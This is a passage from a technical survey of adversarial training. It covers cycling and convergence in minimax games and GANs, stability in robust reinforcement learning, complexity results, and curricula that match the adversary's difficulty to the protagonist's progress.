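With h = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, so 100 steps reduce the distance to about 61 per cent of its starting value. Each step needs two gradient calculations. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that needs only one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous lookahead. For this game, that version is equivalent to an optimistic step, which uses the last change in the gradient to predict the next change.

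Another option is to leave the updates alone and average all the positions the players have visited. The average of points spread around a circle lies near its centre. Gidel and colleagues show that with alternating steps, the average's distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/(ht), where t is the number of steps, even though the players themselves never get closer. With simultaneous steps, the spiral eventually grows faster than averaging can cancel it, so the average diverges too.

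The following distances come from applying each rule with h = 0.1 for 100 steps, starting from x = 1 and y = 0:

| Update rule | Gradient calculations per player | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 100 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 100 | 1.02 |
| Alternating, average of all positions | 100 | 0.19 |
| Extragradient | 200 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 100 | 0.61 |

Averaging gives the best result here, but it relies on the payoff being linear in each number, which makes playing the average position as good as playing each position in turn. A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so a network with averaged parameters can behave unlike any of the networks that were averaged.

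### A generator and a discriminator with one parameter each

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a generative adversarial network to almost the same game. The real data consist of a single value, 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives any value v the score ψv, where a higher score means that the value looks more artificial. The players' shared objective is

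L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

where f is an increasing function that depends on the type of network. The discriminator raises L and the generator lowers it. If f(t) = t, this is the game xy. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of f at 0 is one half, so near the solution the players move as they would in xy with half the step size.

Suppose θ starts above 0. The discriminator raises ψ to mark the generator's output as artificial, and the generator responds by moving θ down towards the real data. But ψ keeps rising for as long as θ is positive, so the discriminator's slope is steepest just as θ reaches 0, where the generator's output matches the real data. The generator overshoots, and the same process happens in reverse with θ below 0. In the limit of infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps spiral outwards at any learning rate,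 and in their simulations alternating steps followed stable cycles.

This happens because, when θ = 0, the discriminator's score at 0 is 0 for every slope ψ. Its loss is therefore the same for every ψ, and no gradient pushes ψ back to its equilibrium value. Something similar can happen with photographs, which lie near a low-dimensional surface. A discriminator can be correct everywhere on that surface and still slope steeply away from it, which pushes a perfect generator off the surface. Nagarajan and Kolter showed earlier that ordinary training converges from a nearby start if the real and generated data instead fill the space around the solution and some further conditions hold.

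Several well-known variants of the loss fail on this example. A Wasserstein network, which limits how steep the discriminator can be, does not generally converge if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) adopts a later loss that produces the same circles unless the designer adds a penalty. A method that fails on this example can still work well in practice, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge of a popular version of the Wasserstein network that also did not converge here.

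### Unstable training in a simple control problem

Cycling does limited damage if the players stay near the solution. In a control problem, a bad update can destroy the system that the protagonist is learning to control. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show this with Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme and a machine whose state is one number s, such as its distance from a target. At every time step,

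s′ = 2.7s − 0.45u − 0.15w

where u is the protagonist's action and w is the adversary's. Left alone, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. Each policy is one number that multiplies the state, with u = −Ks and w = −Ls, so together they give

s′ = ms, where m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

The system is stable if m is between −1 and 1. The cost at each step is s² + u² − 2.0736w², which the protagonist lowers and the adversary raises. The last term charges the adversary for pushing, as in H-infinity control. Starting from s = 1, a stable system has the total cost

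C(K, L) = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − m²)

The equilibrium is at about K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

In their first failure, training starts from K = −4.6, a sensible choice that gives m = 0.63 when the adversary does nothing. The scheme then freezes K and improves L. The cost is about 37 at L = 0, 51 at L = 1 and 103 at L = 2, and it rises without limit as L approaches 2.47, where m reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best response, and following the gradient makes the system unstable, even with steps of 10⁻¹⁰.

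The other failure starts from K = −6.6. This time the adversary has a best response, and 100 updates bring it to L = −2.56. The scheme then freezes L and improves K. As K rises towards −2.92, m approaches 1 again, but now the numerator is negative, so the cost falls without limit. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state, however large the penalty. The protagonist can therefore keep lowering its cost by letting the state grow, which is the opposite of what the designer wanted.

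Zhang, Hu and Başar give a pair of conditions that prevent both failures. The protagonist must begin with a robustly stable policy, meaning one that stays stable against the adversary's best response. For this machine, their general condition reduces to

0.104 · √(1 + K²) < 1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|

The left side measures how strongly the adversary's pushes affect the cost, and the right side is the margin of stability without an adversary. Values of K between about −8.22 and −3.78 are stable without an adversary, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 satisfy the condition, so K = −4.6 is a bad starting value and K = −6.6 is a good one.

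The adversary must also train much more than the protagonist. For each value of K, the adversary trains from L = 0 until it reaches its best response. The protagonist then takes one small step against it, and the adversary trains again. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if this double loop starts from a robustly stable K, every later K is robustly stable too, as long as the protagonist's step size stays below a limit that they calculate. The protagonist converges to the equilibrium, and its error after N steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

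They also found a way to repair a bad starting K. The condition holds exactly when the controlled system's H-infinity norm, the most it can amplify a disturbance, is less than 1. The designer can calculate this norm and adjust K by gradient steps until the norm falls below 1. After this repair, training that had started from K = −4.6 converged even with one update per player per turn. In other simulations, single alternating updates and simultaneous updates also usually worked from a robustly stable start, although some runs with several adversary updates per turn failed. The proof does not cover these variants.

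If the adversary's force is capped, as in Pinto and colleagues' work, the total penalty for an episode cannot grow without limit in quite the same way, but a balancing robot can still fall over every time. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and the protagonist then visits states that are a distorted sample of the task. They address this by adding a stability constraint to training.

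### Why deep networks are harder

The control problem has a convenient property. Its cost is not a simple bowl in K or an upturned bowl in L, yet every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. Games between deep networks offer no such assurance, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Let x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and let the protagonist's cost be

f(x, y) = y² − 2xy

If the protagonist commits first, the adversary chooses the end of its range with the opposite sign to x, and the cost is 1 + 2|x|. The protagonist's best choice is x = 0, with a cost of 1. If the adversary commits first, the protagonist matches its sign, and the cost is y² − 2|y|. The adversary's best choice is y = 0, with a cost of 0. The order of play changes the result, so there is no equilibrium in single values of x and y.

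In a generative adversarial network, the order in which the two networks are optimized can determine whether the generator produces varied pictures. A generator trained to completion against a frozen discriminator does best by producing only the picture that the discriminator rates as most realistic, which is mode collapse. The discriminator can then learn to reject that picture, and the generator moves to another. If the generator were instead fixed first and the discriminator then fully trained against it, the generator would be penalized for a lack of variety. Alternating gradient updates do not enforce either order.

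Since global solutions are out of reach for deep networks, researchers look for local ones. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local minimax point (x*, y*) by two requirements. First, no small change in y raises the cost. Second, x* is a local minimum of the worst nearby cost,

g(x) = max of f(x, y) over all y within ε of y*

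for every sufficiently small ε. The definition keeps the order of play, because the adversary may respond after x changes.

The game y² − 2xy has no local minimax point, so an algorithm designed to stop only at such points would never stop. The cost curves upwards in y, so the adversary can be at a local maximum only at one end of its range. Near y = 1 the worst cost is 1 − 2x, which falls as x increases, so the protagonist moves towards x = 1. At x = 1, however, y = 1 is no longer a local maximum, because a slightly smaller y gives a higher cost. The same happens at the other end with the signs reversed.

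A weaker requirement is that neither player can improve much by following its own gradient. Points that meet this requirement, called stationary points, always exist for smooth games on bounded ranges, but they may be worthless as guarantees. In this example, x = y = 1 is a stationary point with a cost of −1, but the adversary could raise the cost to 3 by switching to y = −1, so e in the minimax bound would be 4.

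Even these weak solutions can be hard to find. A single learner that minimises a smooth loss can bring its gradient below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², because each step lowers the loss by a measurable amount. But *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that approximate local solutions of a minimax game, though they exist, are PPAD-complete to find. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but for which no fast general method of finding one is known. The standard example is to find the end of a path in an enormous network of one-way paths, given only where that path starts. The path must end somewhere, but following it step by step may take exponentially long.

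That proof used joint constraints, where one player's choice restricts the other's. But an adversary that may push with up to 100 newtons normally has that limit whatever the protagonist does. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has a separate range. Earlier hardness proofs for other games make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game an incentive to imitate also gives the opponent an incentive to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode the parts of a logic circuit in the distance between the players' numbers, where a large distance means 1 and a small one means 0. Every stationary point then gives a solution either to the circuit or to another PPAD-hard problem embedded in the game.

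Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the assumption that PPAD problems are hard. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns about the game only by evaluating the cost and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε or in the number of parameters, even if it can do unlimited computation between evaluations. A cleverer update rule therefore cannot avoid this exponential worst case.

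Restricting the game to simple objectives does not make it much easier to solve. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when the objective's terms multiply at most two variables. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also proves this for quadratic objectives and extends it to games between two teams of two players. Both results apply to high-precision solutions, and the second paper leaves open whether a rough approximation might be easier to find.

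*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves a milder limit for games in which each player chooses one number. To reach error ε, any deterministic method needs a number of evaluations that grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, so an error 100 times smaller can require 10 times as much work. That is practical with two numbers, but it rules out the very fast convergence that simpler problems allow.

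These theorems show that no efficient update rule can work for every smooth game, so a guarantee has to use some special structure, like that of the control problem above. A game is also tractable if the cost is concave in the adversary's choice, because the best response is then easy to compute. The theorems all concern worst cases that researchers constructed to be difficult, so they do not show that a walking robot and its adversary form a hard game.

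### Cycles that come from the game

In the game xy, each player has a single safe choice at 0, and a better update rule converges to it. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another. If each player's policy can only play a single move, no pair of policies is an equilibrium, so no update rule can converge to one. A player that keeps learning the best response to its opponent's latest move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

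Each new policy in this cycle beats the opponent it trained against, so the training scores show a win at every step even though the policy may lose to strategies that earlier versions could beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that has learned scissors loses to rock, which an earlier version beat by playing paper. Strategies that beat one another in a loop like this are called intransitive. A network that trains only against the latest opponent gets no examples of older strategies, so updates for the current match can overwrite the skills it needs against them. In the earlier game of left and right pushes, a robot that always responds to the latest adversary keeps switching its stance and never learns that choosing by coin toss would guarantee 6.

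If the players can randomise, rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which both choose each move a third of the time. Whether training reaches it depends on the update rule. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies a related case, where a function turns each player's parameters into a probability, and the players use these probabilities as their strategies in a simple zero-sum game with a randomised equilibrium. From suitable starting points, gradient play circles that equilibrium without converging to it or spiralling away. From others, it can stop at a point where a player's function is flat, even though the resulting strategies are not an equilibrium of the game.

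A designer therefore cannot identify the cause from oscillating scores alone, but can test for it by changing the update rule while keeping the same set of policies. If extragradient or smaller alternating steps remove the oscillation, the update rule was responsible. If the oscillation persists, the set may contain no single policy that is safe against every opponent, in which case the designer needs to allow randomisation or combine several policies.

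### Remedies for the update rule

Unequal learning rates are meant to let one player stay close to its best response while the other changes slowly. They don't help on xy, because a larger y is always better for the adversary while x is positive, so it has no best response to stay close to. With steps of size h₁ for the protagonist and h₂ for the adversary, the circle becomes an ellipse, and simultaneous updates still spiral outwards at a rate set by 1 + h₁h₂. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that unequal rates did not help their one-parameter network.

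The picture changes if the adversary's objective curves downwards in y:

f(x, y) = xy − (γ/2)y²

The adversary's best response is now y = x/γ. If it learns much faster than the protagonist, y stays near that value, and the protagonist's slope is close to x/γ, so its updates always push x back towards 0. According to *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023), earlier work proved a general version of this. When the adversary learns much faster than the protagonist, and under mild conditions, the stable end points of gradient training are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. The result does not cover runs that never settle.

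Regularisation adds such curvature on purpose. With the extra term, simultaneous steps of equal size multiply the squared distance by an average of

1 − γh + h²

for γ below 2, so the spiral turns inwards once γ is greater than h. With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, 100 steps reduce the distance to about 1 per cent of its starting value, far less than the 61 per cent that extragradient reaches. Mescheder and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind on the discriminator's slope at real data,

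R = (γ/2) · E[ ‖∇D(x)‖² ]

and prove that with it, training converges from any start sufficiently close to a solution. Their proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. On the one-parameter network, adding random noise to the real and generated data has a similar effect.

Mescheder and colleagues tested the penalty on image generators, including one for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet and one for faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Training quickly ended in mode collapse without the penalty but was stable with it. In a more systematic comparison on four simple two-dimensional datasets, with six network designs, the penalty gave only slightly better results than training without it. The penalty therefore mattered most on the difficult image tasks, where they could not measure convergence directly and instead described the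 outcome.

A perfect generator leaves the discriminator with nothing to detect, so penalising the discriminator's slope does not move the solution. But if the adversary has to keep attacking, a penalty can change what the protagonist learns. Suppose the protagonist chooses x to minimise (x − 1)(y − 1) and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 1. Subtracting (γ/2)y² as a penalty on the adversary leaves the adversary's solution at 1 but moves the protagonist's to 1 + γ. Training is then stable, but it produces a policy for a slightly different game.

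Optimistic and extragradient steps avoid this distortion because they do not change the objective. Gidel and colleagues combined such steps and averaging with standard training methods for image generators. On CIFAR-10, they report results 4 to 6 per cent better than an earlier published result on two measures of image quality. The earlier work controlled the discriminator differently, so the update rule may not account for the whole gain.

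Langevin noise, named after a model of particles in a fluid, adds a random push to every gradient step. It does not cure rotation either. If each player on xy adds independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared distance after a simultaneous step is

(1 + h²)(x² + y²) + 2σ²

which is larger than without noise. The method has a different purpose, which is to make the parameters wander over many good strategies instead of settling on one, so that samples from the run approximate a randomised strategy. In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues used it to train pairs of policies for simulated robots, and reported that the protagonists coped better with changed test conditions than those from existing methods. Such noise may also help a protagonist leave a poor stationary point.

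Noise that depends on the players' position can stabilise training. *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (2023) adds a controller based on random motion to the one-parameter network and proves that the players approach the solution exponentially fast from any starting point. Noise proportional to the players' distance from the solution can pull them towards it, because a percentage gain followed by an equal percentage loss leaves a net loss. A distance that grows by 20 per cent and then shrinks by 20 per cent ends at 96 per cent of its original value.

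Parameter averaging is the remedy that takes the least computation, since it needs only a running average like the one Pan used to undo catastrophic overfitting. On xy with alternating steps of 0.1, an average over roughly the last 1,000 steps circles the solution about 1 per cent as far away as the players do. For networks, averaging works best when the run stays in a region where small parameter changes have nearly linear effects, and it cannot fix a run that is diverging.

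### Remedies for circular games

If the best response to the latest opponent is an old strategy, the protagonist needs to keep facing old opponents. The simplest method saves copies of both players during training and draws opponents from the whole collection. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always responds to the average of its opponent's past moves still changes its move from time to time, but the proportions of the three moves slowly approach one third each. The designer then has to deploy the mixture of saved policies, because the last policy alone is as easy to beat as ever, unless its network can represent a randomised strategy or has found a single strategy that works against all the old opponents, like the wide stance that withstands pushes from both sides.

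Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture more carefully. The program keeps a set of policies for each player and plays every pair to fill in a table of average returns. It solves the small game defined by this table for an equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each policy. For each player, it then trains a best response to the opponent's mixture, adds it to that player's set and repeats.

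Suppose both players begin with rock alone. The best response is paper, which beats rock, so the equilibrium between the two moves is to play paper every time. The best response to paper is scissors. With all three moves in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. The process then stops because no new policy can gain anything. The gain of the newest best response estimates e in the minimax bound, so the stopping rule also indicates how close the policies are to equilibrium. But every round requires a full training run, and the estimate is too low if that run fails. The table also grows with the square of the number of policies, and a realistic game may need far more than three. Liang and colleagues followed the same plan on simulated robots, using weighted mixtures of earlier adversaries.

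A league trains many policies at the same time and gives them different jobs. DeepMind used one to train AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, described in 2019. The main agents trained against the whole league, including frozen copies of earlier agents, and played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, so it could specialise in a strategy that worked only until the main agents learned to counter it.

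DeepMind compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment on one map with one pairing of the game's factions. It rated each agent's overall strength and measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions. Agents that trained only against their current selves had high ratings but forgot more than agents that also trained against past opponents. Doing badly against one abandoned strategy barely lowers an agent's rating, because the rating averages over many matches. The lowest win rate does show this weakness, but only for strategies that some earlier agent had already found.

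## How can the adversary's difficulty be matched to the protagonist?

The right level of difficulty rises as the protagonist learns, so a setting that works at the start of a run may be far too easy by the end. Designers have tried to match the difficulty to the protagonist's progress by adjusting the adversary's competence, budget or objective. Most of these methods need a measure of how well the protagonist is doing, and a poor measure can undo their advantage.

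### An adversary that starts out random

Quantal adversarial reinforcement learning, the method of Reddi and colleagues, starts with the adversary's temperature high and lowers it during training, so the pushes go from random to nearly a best response. The objective adds two terms to the usual zero-sum game:

max over μ of min over ν of J(μ, ν) + β·H(μ) − α·H(ν)

H is entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. The adversary lowers the whole expression, so its temperature α sets how much it gains from acting at random, and β does the same for the protagonist. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions without always choosing the best one. As both temperatures approach zero, the solution becomes a Nash equilibrium.

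With a random adversary, the protagonist has an ordinary learning problem. Lowering α turns this gradually into the much harder minimax problem, which the protagonist then meets with some skill already in place. A fixed cooling schedule could still outpace it, so the program sets the temperature according to the protagonist's return. It draws α from a probability distribution p, and after each round of training it updates p by solving

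minimise D(p ‖ p*) subject to E[J] ≥ ξ and D(p ‖ p_old) ≤ δ

D measures how much two distributions differ. The target p* has a mean of 0.001, which makes the adversary almost perfectly rational. The first condition keeps the protagonist's average return above a threshold ξ, and the second prevents sudden jumps in difficulty.

The toy game of left and right pushes illustrates the threshold. Suppose ξ = 4 and, for simplicity, there is a single temperature α instead of a distribution. A robot that always braces left earns 10 − 8q if the adversary pushes from the right with probability q. It earns at least 4 only if q is at most 75 per cent, so α can't fall below about 7.3. Once the robot learns to choose its side by coin toss, it earns 6 at every temperature, and α can fall to zero.

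Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each, and deliberately let the adversaries apply strong forces. The table shows percentage changes relative to the same learning algorithm trained without an adversary. "Robustness" refers to tests without an adversary in which properties such as mass and friction were changed. The performance figures appear to come from tests in which each frozen protagonist faced a new adversary trained against it, although the paper also calls them nominal performance.

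| Training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin noise | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Temperature lowered automatically | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because both methods adjust the adversary by a similar rule. One draws a force limit from a distribution that shifts upwards while the protagonist's return stays above the threshold, and the other draws a temperature. Lowering the temperature worked much better. One possible reason, which the experiments do not test, is that a random adversary with the full budget occasionally pushes hard from the beginning, whereas an adversary with a small force limit never does.

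In another task, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of the route. Pinto and colleagues' method settled on a poor policy. The robot trained with falling temperatures learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. Of the alternatives, only the automatic force curriculum produced a robot that could sometimes do the same.

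The designer still has to choose the threshold ξ. If ξ is too high, the temperature may never fall far enough for the protagonist to face a competent adversary. If it is too low, the rule allows the one-sided contests it was meant to prevent.

### Rewarding the adversary for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock used a simpler remedy for disengagement in their evolving populations. Instead of rewarding parasites for every win, they gave each one the fitness

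f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is the parasite's score divided by the best score in its generation. The number λ, which they call virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. Fitness peaks at x = λ. With λ = 1, the parasite with the most wins is the fittest, as usual. With λ = 0.75, a parasite with three-quarters as many wins as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best itself has 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best parasite has a fitness of 0, the same as one that never wins.

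Parasites that sometimes lose prevent all the hosts from getting the same score. In the game of counting ones, populations with virulence fixed at λ = 0.75 stayed engaged throughout a typical run, and both hosts and parasites reached higher levels than either would have reached alone. When virulence was too low, the populations stayed engaged but tended to stagnate short of the best solution.

The formula can prevent disengagement but can't end it. If every parasite beats every host, x is 1 for all of them, and they all have the same fitness whatever the value of λ. The designer also has to choose λ in advance, although one population's advantage may be hard to judge and may change during the run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe a method that adjusts it automatically. With the settings that earlier work had found to suit several tasks, virulence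 changes in each generation t by

Δ(t) = 0.3·Δ(t−1) + 0.7 × 0.0125 × (0.56 − X(t))

where X is the population's average score. An average above 0.56 lowers virulence and an average below it raises virulence. If the parasites' average stays at 0.9, virulence eventually falls by about 0.004 per generation, so moving from 1 to 0.75 takes roughly 60 generations. A population that pulls ahead faster than that can still break away.

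Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge propose a more direct intervention that needs no such settings. It measures the gap δ between the two populations' average scores, and acts whenever the gap has grown since the previous generation. In the stronger population, copies of the worst members replace the best. In the weaker one, copies of the best replace the worst. For a population of n, the number of replacements is

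κ = n · δ^(1/δ)

rounded up. With 25 members, a gap of 0.5 leads to 7 replacements and a gap of 0.8 to 19, although once κ exceeds half the population some of these swaps have no effect. At a gap of 1 nothing changes, so this method also has to act before disengagement is complete. In the counting game it kept populations engaged better than automatic virulence did and was about as good at finding the best solution. That game has a single measure of quality and no strategies that beat one another in a loop, so it says little about harder contests.

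An earlier method, which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge trace to a 2002 study of cellular automata, gave the highest reward to test cases that candidates solved half the time. Pass-or-fail training also wastes the fewest groups of attempts at this success rate. But a protagonist may succeed half the time either because it has partly learned a skill or because the outcome depends on chance, which learning can't change.

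### Raising the budget in steps

A curriculum on the adversary's budget is the most intuitive approach, since the designer can begin with small disturbances and increase them. The increases can fail if one stage of training goes badly. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, studied this with agents that play Atari games from screen images. The attack changes each pixel by at most ε, and the curriculum raises ε by one brightness level out of 255 at a time.

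A naive curriculum trains once at each level and moves on regardless of the result. Wu and Vorobeychik's version may train several times at a level, always starting from the best agent so far. The program scores each resulting agent by

V = R(no attack) + ½·[ R(current ε) + R(previous ε) ]

where R is the average game score. It keeps the agent with the highest V and moves to the next level. The score without an attack is part of the rule because agents that play the ordinary game well tend to train more stably in later stages. In one variant, the program also tests the agent at higher levels and skips those that it can already withstand.

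They generated the training attacks in two ways. One was a single gradient step from a random start, as in Wong and colleagues' image experiments. The other calculated bounds on how far the network's outputs could move under any allowed change, and trained the agent against those bounds. These are the average scores on the game BankHeist, under the most damaging of several attacks:

| Training | No attack | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
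|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1326 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks at one fixed level | 1271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacks, naive curriculum | 1311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacks, best of several runs | 1286 | 1144 | 989 | 251 |
| The same, with skipping | 1308 | 1096 | 664 | 587 |
| Bounds, naive curriculum | 1272 | 1168 | 60 | 9 |
| Bounds, best of up to three runs | 1226 | 1226 | 1224 | 229 |
| Bounds first, then attacks | 1215 | 1093 | 1011 | 962 |

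The rows for training with attacks exaggerate the benefit of repeated runs, because the naive curriculum started from an ordinary agent while the more elaborate one started from an agent that could already withstand changes of three levels. The comparison between the two curricula with bounds is cleaner, because both started from the same kind of robust agent. Their scores were nearly equal at ε = 5, but at ε = 10 the naive version scored 60 and the version with retries scored 1,224. This fits the idea that one failed stage can spoil all the later ones, though retries also mean more training, at 4.5 million frames of play per attempt.

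Skipping levels where the agent already passes a test had mixed effects. On BankHeist, it more than doubled the score at ε = 15 but reduced it at ε = 10. On another game, Freeway, it lowered the score from 28.8 to 20.0 at ε = 10 and raised it from 17.4 to 20.8 at ε = 20. Skipping saves training time, but the agent may still benefit from practice at a level it has passed.

The attacks in this study followed fixed rules, so the curriculum did not have to adapt to a second learner. Some agents trained with bounds masked their gradients, which were so close to zero that a many-step attack could miss the agents' weaknesses. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore added an attack that tried 1,000 random starting points for each image. If a curriculum raises the budget whenever the protagonist seems robust but tests it with a weak attack, the protagonist may advance by masking its gradients without becoming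 robust.

Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2020, keeps the limit on pixel changes fixed but weakens the attack's search within that limit. An ordinary many-step attack continues to raise the loss after the classifier has made a mistake. The friendly version stops once the picture is misclassified, or a few steps later, and the number of extra steps can grow during training. If a change of 4 brightness levels is enough to fool the classifier, the classifier trains on a picture changed by about that much, even when the limit is 8. Pictures that are easy to misclassify therefore get a mild attack, while those the classifier handles well get nearly the full one.

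### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Curricula on force or temperature still end with a minimax adversary. If the budget includes a push that no policy can withstand, a competent adversary will eventually use it. Regret removes much of that incentive. In a situation θ, the protagonist's regret is

regret(μ, θ) = max over μ′ of J(μ′, θ) − J(μ, θ)

which is the best return that any policy could achieve there, minus the return that the protagonist gets. The earlier robot could walk fast, walk carefully or stand still, and its best possible returns were 10 with no push, 6 with a light push and 1 with a heavy push. Subtracting each policy's own returns gives these regrets:

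| | No push | Light push | Heavy push | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk fast | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Walk carefully | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stand still | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Standing still is the minimax policy, but it has by far the largest regret. Careful walking is the best single policy by regret. A robot that can randomise does better by walking fast in an average of three episodes out of seven and carefully in the rest, which lowers the largest average regret to about 1.7.

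The adversary's behaviour also changes. Against a careful walker, it now earns the most by not pushing, because the robot then loses 3 through unnecessary caution. The heavy push earns it only 1. This objective therefore penalises a policy for being too cautious as well as too fragile.

Training with regret requires an estimate of the best achievable return. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets this estimate from a second agent. One network designs environments, for instance by placing walls and a goal in a maze, and the protagonist and the second agent both try to solve them. The designer's reward is the second agent's return minus the protagonist's. The reward is zero if walls seal off the goal, because both agents fail, and it is also zero if both solve the maze equally well. It is positive only when the second agent does better, which proves that a better result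 was possible.

This should produce a curriculum without a schedule, because once the protagonist can solve a maze as well as the second agent, the designer has to find a different one. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax designer, which was free to make the goal unreachable and got the highest reward by doing so. Protagonists trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes. The idea had a precursor in simulated evolution. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that in 1998 Ficici and Pollack rewarded test cases that were easy for one "friendly" population and hard for a "hostile" one.

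*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) defines regret differently, as a policy's value without an adversary minus its value with one. By this definition, a robot that stands still has no regret, because pushes don't lower its return, while the fast and careful walkers have regrets of 10 and 7. Minimising this quantity alone would bring back the problem that PAIRED was designed to avoid.

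Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can be too conservative, so one version of their method adds a second policy that maximises ordinary return and trains a network to choose between the two. They also approximate the objective's exact quantity by adding up, over all time steps, how much the immediate reward could fall if the reported state were false. Computing the exact quantity would require a search over every possible adversary, and the problem can't be broken down into the one-step problems that standard algorithms solve. On the simulated HalfCheetah, their version for continuous control earned a return of 4,426 when undisturbed and 4,387 under random false readings, while a protagonist trained with a learned adversary earned 6,289 and 3,414. Their policy's return was far steadier, but its undisturbed return was nearly a third lower.

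### Excluding impossible tasks

A designer may care only about situations where a reasonable result is possible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines a situation as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. The adversary plays the usual minimax game in feasible situations and receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one.

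The best policy depends on the threshold. In the table of pushes, a threshold of 5 rules out the heavy push, under which no policy earns more than 1, so the robot should walk carefully. A threshold of 7 also rules out the light push, so the robot should walk fast. With a threshold of 1 or less, every push is feasible and the robot should stand still again. Choosing λ is easier than listing every forbidden disturbance, but it still requires a judgement about how bad conditions will be in deployment.

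Lanier and colleagues compared several objectives in a small grid world where the protagonist searches for a hidden goal on a platform surrounded by lava. The protagonist loses 1 point per step, an episode lasts at most 20 steps, and stepping into lava ends it with a penalty of 15. The adversary can put the goal in the lava. A minimax adversary always did so, and the protagonist learned to jump into the lava at once, because searching would only have lost it more points. Training on random goals had the same effect, since most possible positions were in the lava. With the feasibility penalty and λ = −10, the adversary used only goals on the platform, and the protagonist learned to search for them.

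Training with regret also gave a worse result than the feasibility penalty, because an impossible task has zero regret only if every policy does equally badly in it, which was not the case here. If the goal is in the lava, a protagonist that searches for all 20 steps loses 20 points, about 5 more than it would have lost by jumping into the lava immediately. The regret adversary therefore still placed some goals in the lava.

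They also trained simulated robots against random sideways forces, and the adversary chose the distribution from which the simulator drew those forces. They used three feasibility thresholds for each of three robots and measured each protagonist's worst average return over the feasible distributions. The minimax adversary consistently made the task impossible, and learning failed. The feasibility method did well at every threshold, while random variation and regret each did well at only some of them. This test favours the feasibility method, because only that method used the threshold that determined which distributions were tested.

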